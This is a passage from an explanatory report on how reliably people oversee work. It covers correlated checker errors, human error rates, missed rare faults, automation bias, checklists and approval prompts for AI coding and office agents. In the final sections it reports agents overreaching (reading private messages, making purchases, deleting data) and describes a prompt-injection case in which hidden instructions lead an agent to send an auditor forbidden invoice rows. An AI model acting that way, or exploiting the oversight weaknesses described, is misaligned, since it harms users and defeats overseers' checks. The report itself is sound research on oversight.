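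The assumptions seem to favor the small checks. All five together take a quarter fewer arithmetic operations than the direct multiplication (11,700 compared with 15,600), but their total load is assumed to be 70% lower. This could be right, since a person can forget each small check once it's finished, and Zhang and colleagues caution that counting operations doesn't measure load. Their model also assumes that a person using a fifth of the effort budget on a small check is as careful as one using the whole budget on the large check. Even with these assumptions, the example works only with five small checks, because four accept too many wrong products and six reject too many correct ones.

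In their general result, too, splitting a review helps only if the small checks are easier by enough to make up for the reviewer putting less effort into each one and having more chances to reject a true claim. Expertise can remove the advantage, because an expert finds the large check easier too. A programmer who knew the payment code well might do better reading the whole change at once.

### Two checkers and a shared mistake

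Instead of adding checks, the company could have two people do the same one. If each person misses 5% of bad rows, independently of the other, and either can block a change, the pair will miss 0.25% of bad rows. Patient Safety Solutions reports the same calculation from a 2005 article on double-checking medicines by ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation. Using two people also blocks more good changes, nearly 10% of them if each person wrongly objects to 5%.

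The chance that two people both miss a case is always the first person's miss rate times the second person's miss rate on the cases the first one missed, which may be unusually hard. ISMP Canada says that errors arising in one person's mind are independent of another person's, but that if the task or a poor display causes the error, both people are likely to make it.

Suppose a column in the refund table is too narrow and cuts off the last digits of long amounts. In 4% of bad rows, the only difference is in the missing digits, so no overseer can see it. Each overseer independently misses 1% of the other bad rows. Each overseer's total miss rate is then 4.96%, close to the 5% above. But both overseers miss 4% plus 96% of 0.01%, or 4.01%, of bad rows. That is 16 times the product of their miss rates, and adding eight more overseers would still leave it at 4%. Widening the column would reduce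 each overseer's miss rate to 1% and the pair's to 0.01%.

Two people can make the same errors even if they never talk and the display is fine, because some rows are harder than others for everyone. As Rovai recounts in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), Eckhardt and Lee developed a theory of this for computer programs in 1985. Let m be the chance that a competent checker misses a particular bad row. Two separate checkers both miss that row with probability m², and the average of m² over all bad rows is the square of the average m plus the variance of m. Multiplying the two checkers' average miss rates therefore gives the correct chance that both miss a bad row only if every bad row is equally hard.

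Nuclear engineers have had formulas for linked human errors since 1983, in a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The formulas start from k, the chance that the second task would fail on its own, and move it towards certainty. For two checkers who each miss 5%, they give:

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With k = 5% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
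| None | k | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Dependence between checkers matters more as they get better. If two checkers each miss one case in 1,000, they would both miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but about one in 20,000 with even "low" dependence.

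The weights in these formulas are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the weights never had a documented basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weights for eight pairs of tasks from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. The estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 5% for THERP's "low" weight and 50% for its "high" weight. The estimates are rough, since no pair shown had failed together more than twice, and probably too high, since every pair shown had failed together at least once.

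In practice, double checks are often not independent. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the double checks the hospital required, but rarely did them independently, and required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors.

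A second checker can also make the first one less careful. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who watched an automated system with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. The team did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they each did about as well as people working alone, and the team did better than one person.

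Redundancy can still help when errors are linked. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same missile-defence program many times, then ran a million inputs through the 48 versions that passed a screening test. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometric mistake. Yet taking a majority vote within groups of three reduced average failures from 387 per version to 131 per group. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. Majority voting removes an error only if no more than one of the three versions makes it.

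Voting among checkers can't correct a wrong definition that they all rely on. Rovai's software compared two satellite catalogues and counted the objects that one listed as in orbit and the other as gone. Two programs, built in very different ways, both gave 932. The correct figure was about 220. Both programs were wrong because they had taken their definitions of the catalogue's status codes from the same faulty file. Rovai then asked AI models to write more checks, in most cases explicitly asking for independent ones, and 72 of 75 reproduced the error.

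Rovai recommends listing everything the two checks have in common and testing each item against its original source. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach to calculating the chance that an error gets through. It multiplies the chance that a draft is wrong by the chance that a wrong draft passes a software check, and then by the chance that an AI validator accepts a wrong draft that has already passed. If the software reliably tests for the property that the error violates, the second probability is zero, and the validator's quality doesn't matter. This guarantee doesn't extend to clinical judgements that nobody has turned into software tests.

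For the refund table, this suggests giving the second overseer different evidence. They could compare the total refunds customers should have received with the total that left the practice bank account, instead of rereading the rows. A column that hides the last digits of an amount doesn't affect either total.

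## How often do people get simple checks wrong, and do checklists help?

The calculations above mostly assumed that an overseer misjudges about one row in 100. Safety engineers have spent decades trying to estimate how often people make such mistakes. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, trace this work to Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers studied human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. THERP, the source of the previous section's formulas for linked errors, was developed for nuclear power plants in the 1970s.

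### Error rates for reading and checking

An engineer using THERP divides a job into small steps and looks up an estimated chance of error for each one. The estimates come from a draft handbook that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1980.

| Mistake | Estimated chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a digital display | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Misread a dial | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% |
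| Misread a graph | 1% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Get simple arithmetic wrong | 1% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Misread a value on a crowded printout | 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Miss someone else's error, using a written procedure | 10% | 5% to 50% |
| Miss someone else's error, with nothing in writing | 20% | 10% to 90% |

The last two rows of the table are closer to what an overseer does than reading a display is, and their error rates are at least 100 times higher. At the display-reading rate, comparing two numbers on a screen would go wrong about 0.2% of the time, because it takes two readings. An overseer would then check 100 refund rows without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 37% at a 1% error rate.

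The estimate falls to 1% if the checker has to do something hands-on, such as taking a measurement. This suggests a simple change to the refund check. The overseer could type each amount from the bank's records into a form and let software compare it with the AI system's table, instead of looking at both numbers and ticking "matches".

The handbook warns that every probability in it is an estimate, and that some were extrapolated from related tasks. The numbers describe work in control rooms full of dials and switches, and none were derived from people reviewing software.

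HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which dates from 1985, uses broader categories. It assigns a 2% chance of error to a routine, well-practised task that takes little skill, and 9% to a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives the figure for a complex task that requires understanding and skill as 16%. The 9% is close to THERP's 10% for checkers, which is reasonable if people tend to check others' work quickly and with little attention.

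### Hurry, stress and poor displays

HEART also lists conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reviewed about 25,000 papers to test the multipliers and found only 180 with usable error data. Unfamiliarity with a task can multiply the chance of error by about 17, time pressure by 11, distraction by 4, inconsistent displays or procedures by 3, emotional stress by 2 and boredom by 1.4. Several of these figures rest on very few studies.

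An analyst who thinks a condition is only partly present scales the multiplier down. If m is the maximum multiplier and p is the proportion of the worst case that applies, the error rate is multiplied by 1 + p(m − 1). For a routine check with a 2% error rate and half the worst time pressure, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 6, which raises the error rate to 12%. The payment overseer, who has one afternoon and has never worked on the payment code, would face both of the largest multipliers.

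In THERP, the estimated error rate for experienced people doubles when they follow fixed steps under moderately high stress, and rises fivefold when they have to keep track of several things or make decisions under the same stress. This favors small, fixed checks, although the handbook calls its stress figures "highly speculative". The estimated rate also doubles when stress is very low, because people make mistakes when they have too little to do.

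SPAR-H, a simplified method that Kelly and Boring include in their course, starts from an error rate of 0.1% for carrying out an action and 1% for a diagnosis. Barely adequate time and a poor layout each multiply either rate by 10, and missing or misleading displays multiply it by 50. A diagnosis with barely adequate time, high stress (a factor of 2) and a poor layout comes to 1% × 10 × 2 × 10 = 200%. To keep the result below 100%, SPAR-H divides the product by 1 + N(M − 1) when three or more conditions are bad, where N is the starting error rate and M is the combined multiplier. Here the divisor is 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.99, so the final error rate is 67%.

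Changing a display can be easier than finding a calmer or more expert overseer. In a worked THERP example from 1983, the NRC considered two operators responding to a leak of reactor coolant. Replacing a chart recorder with a digital meter cut the basic chance of misreading the pressure from 0.6% to 0.1%. Together with a more readable graph, this cut the operators' overall calculated chance of failure by about 40%, from 7.3% to 4.2%. These figures come from the handbook's estimates, and nobody measured the improvement.

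### Why people miss rare faults

None of these figures accounts for how often there is anything to find. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

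An overseer can look at a row in a refund table for as long as they want, whereas a double jump is over in a moment and anyone whose attention lapses will miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, in which a radiologist can study an image until ready to move on. People still miss rare things when they can look for as long as they want.

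People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of rare targets in some experiments.

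Training doesn't remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic over several months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images as a separate set, in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found the effect in US airport security officers and in drivers watching for hazards. *Individual differences* also cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, but this is weaker evidence for the effect because it comes from undercover tests in which agents tried to get banned items through checkpoints, so rarity wasn't the only difficulty.

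People may miss rare targets for several reasons. Someone who rarely finds anything becomes more willing to answer "nothing there" and spends less time looking before doing so. In eye-tracking studies, people often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed, and when they did look at one, they were more likely to dismiss it than if it had been common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments, people got into the habit of pressing the "absent" key.

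Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the effect to mind wandering. They asked 60 people to look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because mind wandering made people slower to answer "absent", whereas making the target rare made them faster.

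An overseer's incentives might make things worse. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, someone who approves every row without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. They may never learn about the fault they missed, while every false alarm holds up a colleague's work. Most of the research is on visual search, which is a different task from reading two columns of numbers, but there is some evidence from office work. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) found that people processing simulated email were worse at spotting malicious messages when these were rarer.

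This is a problem for oversight because a better AI system makes faults rarer, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of the better system. In the luggage experiment, half the bags contained a tool at first and people missed 7% of the tools, so 3.5% of all bags got through with a tool inside. When only 1% of bags contained a tool, people missed 30% of the tools, so 0.3% of all bags got through with one. Tools became 50 times rarer, but the share of bags that got through with one fell only about 12-fold.

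One possible remedy is to plant fake faults so that the overseer finds something more often. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. *Individual differences* reports that the only one that helped was adding short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, but this also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets was no better than having two people screen each image.

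The planted faults may also need to resemble the real ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target, and they missed more of one kind when the experimenters made it rarer while keeping the total number of targets the same. An overseer who regularly catches planted refunds with the wrong amount might still overlook the one refund that went to the wrong customer.

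### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow an instruction that other evidence contradicts.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong and the experimenters had told them the gauges were reliable.

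The most useful review is by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012), who examined 74 studies, many of them on software that advises doctors. Pooling the studies with suitable data, they found that people who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received none (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The effect can be much larger than this average. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 45% for the most experienced.

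David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017) reviewed 18 studies and argued that people are more prone to automation bias when the machine's answer is hard to verify. If they are right, simplifying checks should help. For example, checking a refund total against one line in the bank's records is easier than interpreting a whole radiology image again to check a suggested category. Even a simple check only helps if the overseer does it, though. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI system's, but participants liked these interfaces less.

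### Checklists in the cockpit

In October 1935 Boeing's new bomber, the Model 299, took off from an airfield in Ohio, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the crew. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that held the tail controls still while the aircraft was parked. They were very experienced, but they had more to remember than in earlier aircraft. US Army pilots responded by writing checklists for the Model 299, which became the B-17.

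Releasing the lock was easy and the crew knew how to do it, but they forgot, which is the kind of error that a checklist addresses. THERP puts the chance of omitting any one step at 0.3% for a written procedure of up to ten steps and 1% for a longer one. If people tick off each step as they do it, the figures fall to 0.1% and 0.3%. But the handbook estimates that people misuse a checklist half the time, for instance by ticking several items at once, and adds that some consider even this optimistic. For inspections, it estimates that an inspector who uses the list properly has a 1% chance of missing a problem, and one who doesn't has a 10% chance. If half of inspectors use it properly, the average is 5.5%.

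For the NASA report *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener observed flights and interviewed airline pilots to study how they use checklists. Some pilots ran several items together or answered from memory without looking at the instrument. Many said they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one because they expected it to be there.

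Two crashes show the difference between skipping a check and getting it wrong. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit never ran the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to extend the flaps for take-off, and the crash killed 156 people. A year later in Dallas, a Delta crew did run their checklist. When one of them called out "flaps", another gave the standard reply for correctly set flaps, but the flaps weren't extended, and fourteen people died in the crash. Running the checklist could have prevented the first accident, but the Delta crew needed a different way of checking the flaps, such as a working alarm.

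### Checklists in hospitals

The best-known medical success with checklists comes from intensive care, where Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) worked with 103 units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Their list had five items: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing catheters the patient no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months.

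The checklist was only part of the program. Hospitals also stocked a cart with the necessary supplies, staff received regular reports of their infection rates, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step unless it was an emergency. The Michigan study had no control group. When England ran a similar program in stages, infections fell, but they were already falling in units that had not yet joined (Julian Bion and colleagues, 2013). Some of the improvement in Michigan might therefore have happened without the program.

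The evidence on surgical checklists conflicts more directly. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Before operating, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the surgical site, and checks that the patient has received any antibiotics they need. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

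David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied hospitals in Ontario that adopted surgical checklists under a provincial reporting requirement. They compared 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, across 101 hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, the rate of death within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths excludes a reduction of much more than 20%, so an effect like the one Haynes and colleagues reported is very unlikely in Ontario.

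Supporters of the checklist replied that Ontario had tested a mandate rather than actual use. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that ticking boxes doesn't prevent complications unless the team does what the boxes describe, and that hospitals had probably reported much more compliance than they achieved. He also thought that three months was too short a time to change how teams work. These explanations are plausible, but they could excuse almost any negative result. Haynes and colleagues' data give Leape's argument some support. Before the checklist was introduced, only 34% of their patients received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked. Afterwards 57% did, so even in a successful program more than 40% of patients missed at least one.

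In a randomized trial, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO surgical checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, choosing at random the order in which surgical specialties started using it. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. The overall reduction in deaths was not statistically significant. On balance, checklists seem to help when staff are trained and carry out the steps, but merely ordering staff to use one may achieve very little.

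A checklist is a good way to make sure the payment overseer asks whether the code can refund more than the original charge, but it won't help them notice that 410 isn't 401. If the company measures compliance by counting ticked boxes, it may get the same result as Ontario.

### Does a second person help?

In the children's hospital study from the previous section, nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only 1% of doses received an independent one, according to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024). Usually the second nurse already knew what the first expected them to find. IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors* reports that these "primed" checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

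Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. People may pay more attention to a check they asked for, or careful nurses may ask for more checks. An observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

An older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that the researchers doubted whether the difference mattered clinically. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, three of them randomized trials. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,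 2026) reports that, of the review's three good-quality studies, one found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, one found no association and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

One of the randomized trials shows where a second person might be useful. Amanda Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave emergency and intensive care nurses, working alone or in pairs, a simulated patient and planted two errors. All of the pairs and 54% of the single nurses noticed a vial of the wrong medicine. Only 33% of the pairs and 9% of the single nurses noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. The trial was small, so these percentages are uncertain, but the pairs did much better when they only had to read a label than when they had to do a calculation.

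Double-checking did much worse in a more urgent simulation. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that could still have been corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and didn't recognize it, much like the Delta crew. In the other 15, the check apparently never reached that step. People also skip much of the procedure when the situation is less urgent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants did a median of one of the seven double-check items, and only 55% noticed that they had the wrong drug.

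Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip checks when they are busy, when no second nurse is available or when the risk seems low. A junior nurse may also hesitate to question a senior one, and two nurses doing a check together may each rely on the other to be careful. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reports the same problems at a British nuclear company, where two-person checks had become a habit and staff assumed that someone else would spot any mistake. The THERP handbook counts no extra benefit from having more than two people repeat a standard check.

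European law nevertheless requires a second person in one case. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Requiring separate confirmation rules out the kind of check most of the nurses did, in which the second person already knows the expected answer. Separation will be harder to enforce than the number of signatures, and even two people who never speak to each other will both see the match the system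 has proposed.

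## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve or refuse them?

An AI agent carries out tasks by running programs, sending emails and so on. The person supervising it often sees only one line of text and two buttons, which is less information than someone confirming a face match has, since they can compare two pictures. Approving or refusing a single proposed action is the simplest oversight task in wide use, and several studies in 2026 examined how well people do it.

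### How an approval prompt works

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the software around the model either carries it out or asks the user first. The software returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session can contain hundreds of these steps. Office agents work the same way, with emails, calendars and payments instead of code.

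Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains when its coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve actions. In Manual mode, the agent can read files in the project folder freely, but it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about that kind of action. Users can also write rules that always allow an action, always forbid it or always ask. Current versions start by default in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user.

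Anthropic introduced auto mode because of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when people have to approve many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Testing whether people are paying attention requires planting a request that they should refuse.

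### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

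Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Apparently, the same things made those commands hard for both the classifier and people to recognize.

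Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. But fatigue can't be the main reason so few commands were refused overall, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

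One reason to be cautious about these numbers is that Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no files of their own to lose, and a developer who might lose a week's work would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, and real threats are often better disguised than a clearly dangerous command. The true rate for working developers could be much higher than 13.6% and still be too low to rely on.

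Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm is probably more likely whoever reviews the actions.

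Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may be easier to judge because they come before the work starts and describe it in ordinary language. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

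### Careful reading isn't always enough

Developers' own accounts are somewhat more favorable than the results of Anthropic's experiment. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

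About three-quarters of respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This would be a sensible use of limited attention if people really did it. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command, so either they behave differently from these developers or people overestimate how well they pick out the requests that matter.

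Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss dangerous actions, because reading a password file or deleting data may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than other developers, perhaps because the heaviest users also hear about the most problems.

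Developers can approve dangerous actions even when they read every prompt. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or showing weaknesses that could lead to this. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information (a few reports involved both). These counts don't measure how common the problems are, since people mostly report what goes wrong, but the reports do show how review fails. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation command, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

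Someone who clicks "approve" without reading makes an execution error. But someone can also read "python3 setup.py" correctly and still approve a script that steals a password. This is a false pass, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

A harmless action can also look alarming or incomprehensible. Zhong and colleagues show an approval prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The user had to approve a shell script that tested whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the new one. The user could have checked the edit in a second if the prompt had shown the line before and after the change.

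Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's steps is much harder than it looks. The user has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects and keep track of the agent's plan, usually while trying to get their own work done. This is a position paper rather than an experiment, but it explains why people might do so badly at a task with only two buttons.

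### Rules that people write in advance

People who tire of deciding one action at a time could decide by category beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The overreach included buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

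Some participants decided on all 18 actions. For others, an AI model let eight actions run automatically and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The rest wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
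|---|---|---|
| Participant decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model passes some actions to participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap with the AI-screened design was 14.5 points but no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

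The rules did little because participants set most of them to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions under this design. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". "Never" would have been the better choice for everyone, because it would have blocked both overreach actions in that category without stopping anything the tasks required. But participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

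People who wrote rules approved more of the same requests, which is harder to explain. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 74% of the rule-writers who saw the prompt agreed, compared with 35% of those who decided on every action. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt. But the assistant still read the private messages of 19 of all 35 rule-writers (54%). Perhaps people felt that the rules already protected them, although Yan's data can't show this. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs.

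Not every approval of overreach is a mistake. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of people approved it under each design, probably because they thought it was helpful. Without that action, approval rates were 32% for people who decided on every action, 40% for people with AI screening and 61% for people who had written rules.

Participants in the AI-screened design approved 46% of the overreach, even though the prompts were in plain language. They saw only ten prompts, so they can't have been very tired, and seven of the ten were overreach, so the faults weren't rare. They may not have compared each action with the assigned task, or they may have compared them and not minded. The study took about 11 minutes and involved nobody's real money or messages, so people might be stricter with their own accounts.

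### When every step is allowed and the result is forbidden

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions that lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal. But if the user approves, the auditor will get the data the user said not to send.

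This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which calls it a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending the file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. The payment company could also face cumulative violations. A refund of 40 euros looks fine on its own, but it is too much if the customer paid 60 euros and has already had 40 back.

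The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each person used one of four interfaces. The plainest gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The other two also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done so far. One listed these events in the order they happened. The other showed the same facts but linked the relevant events and described their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instruction.

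| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with assembled consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

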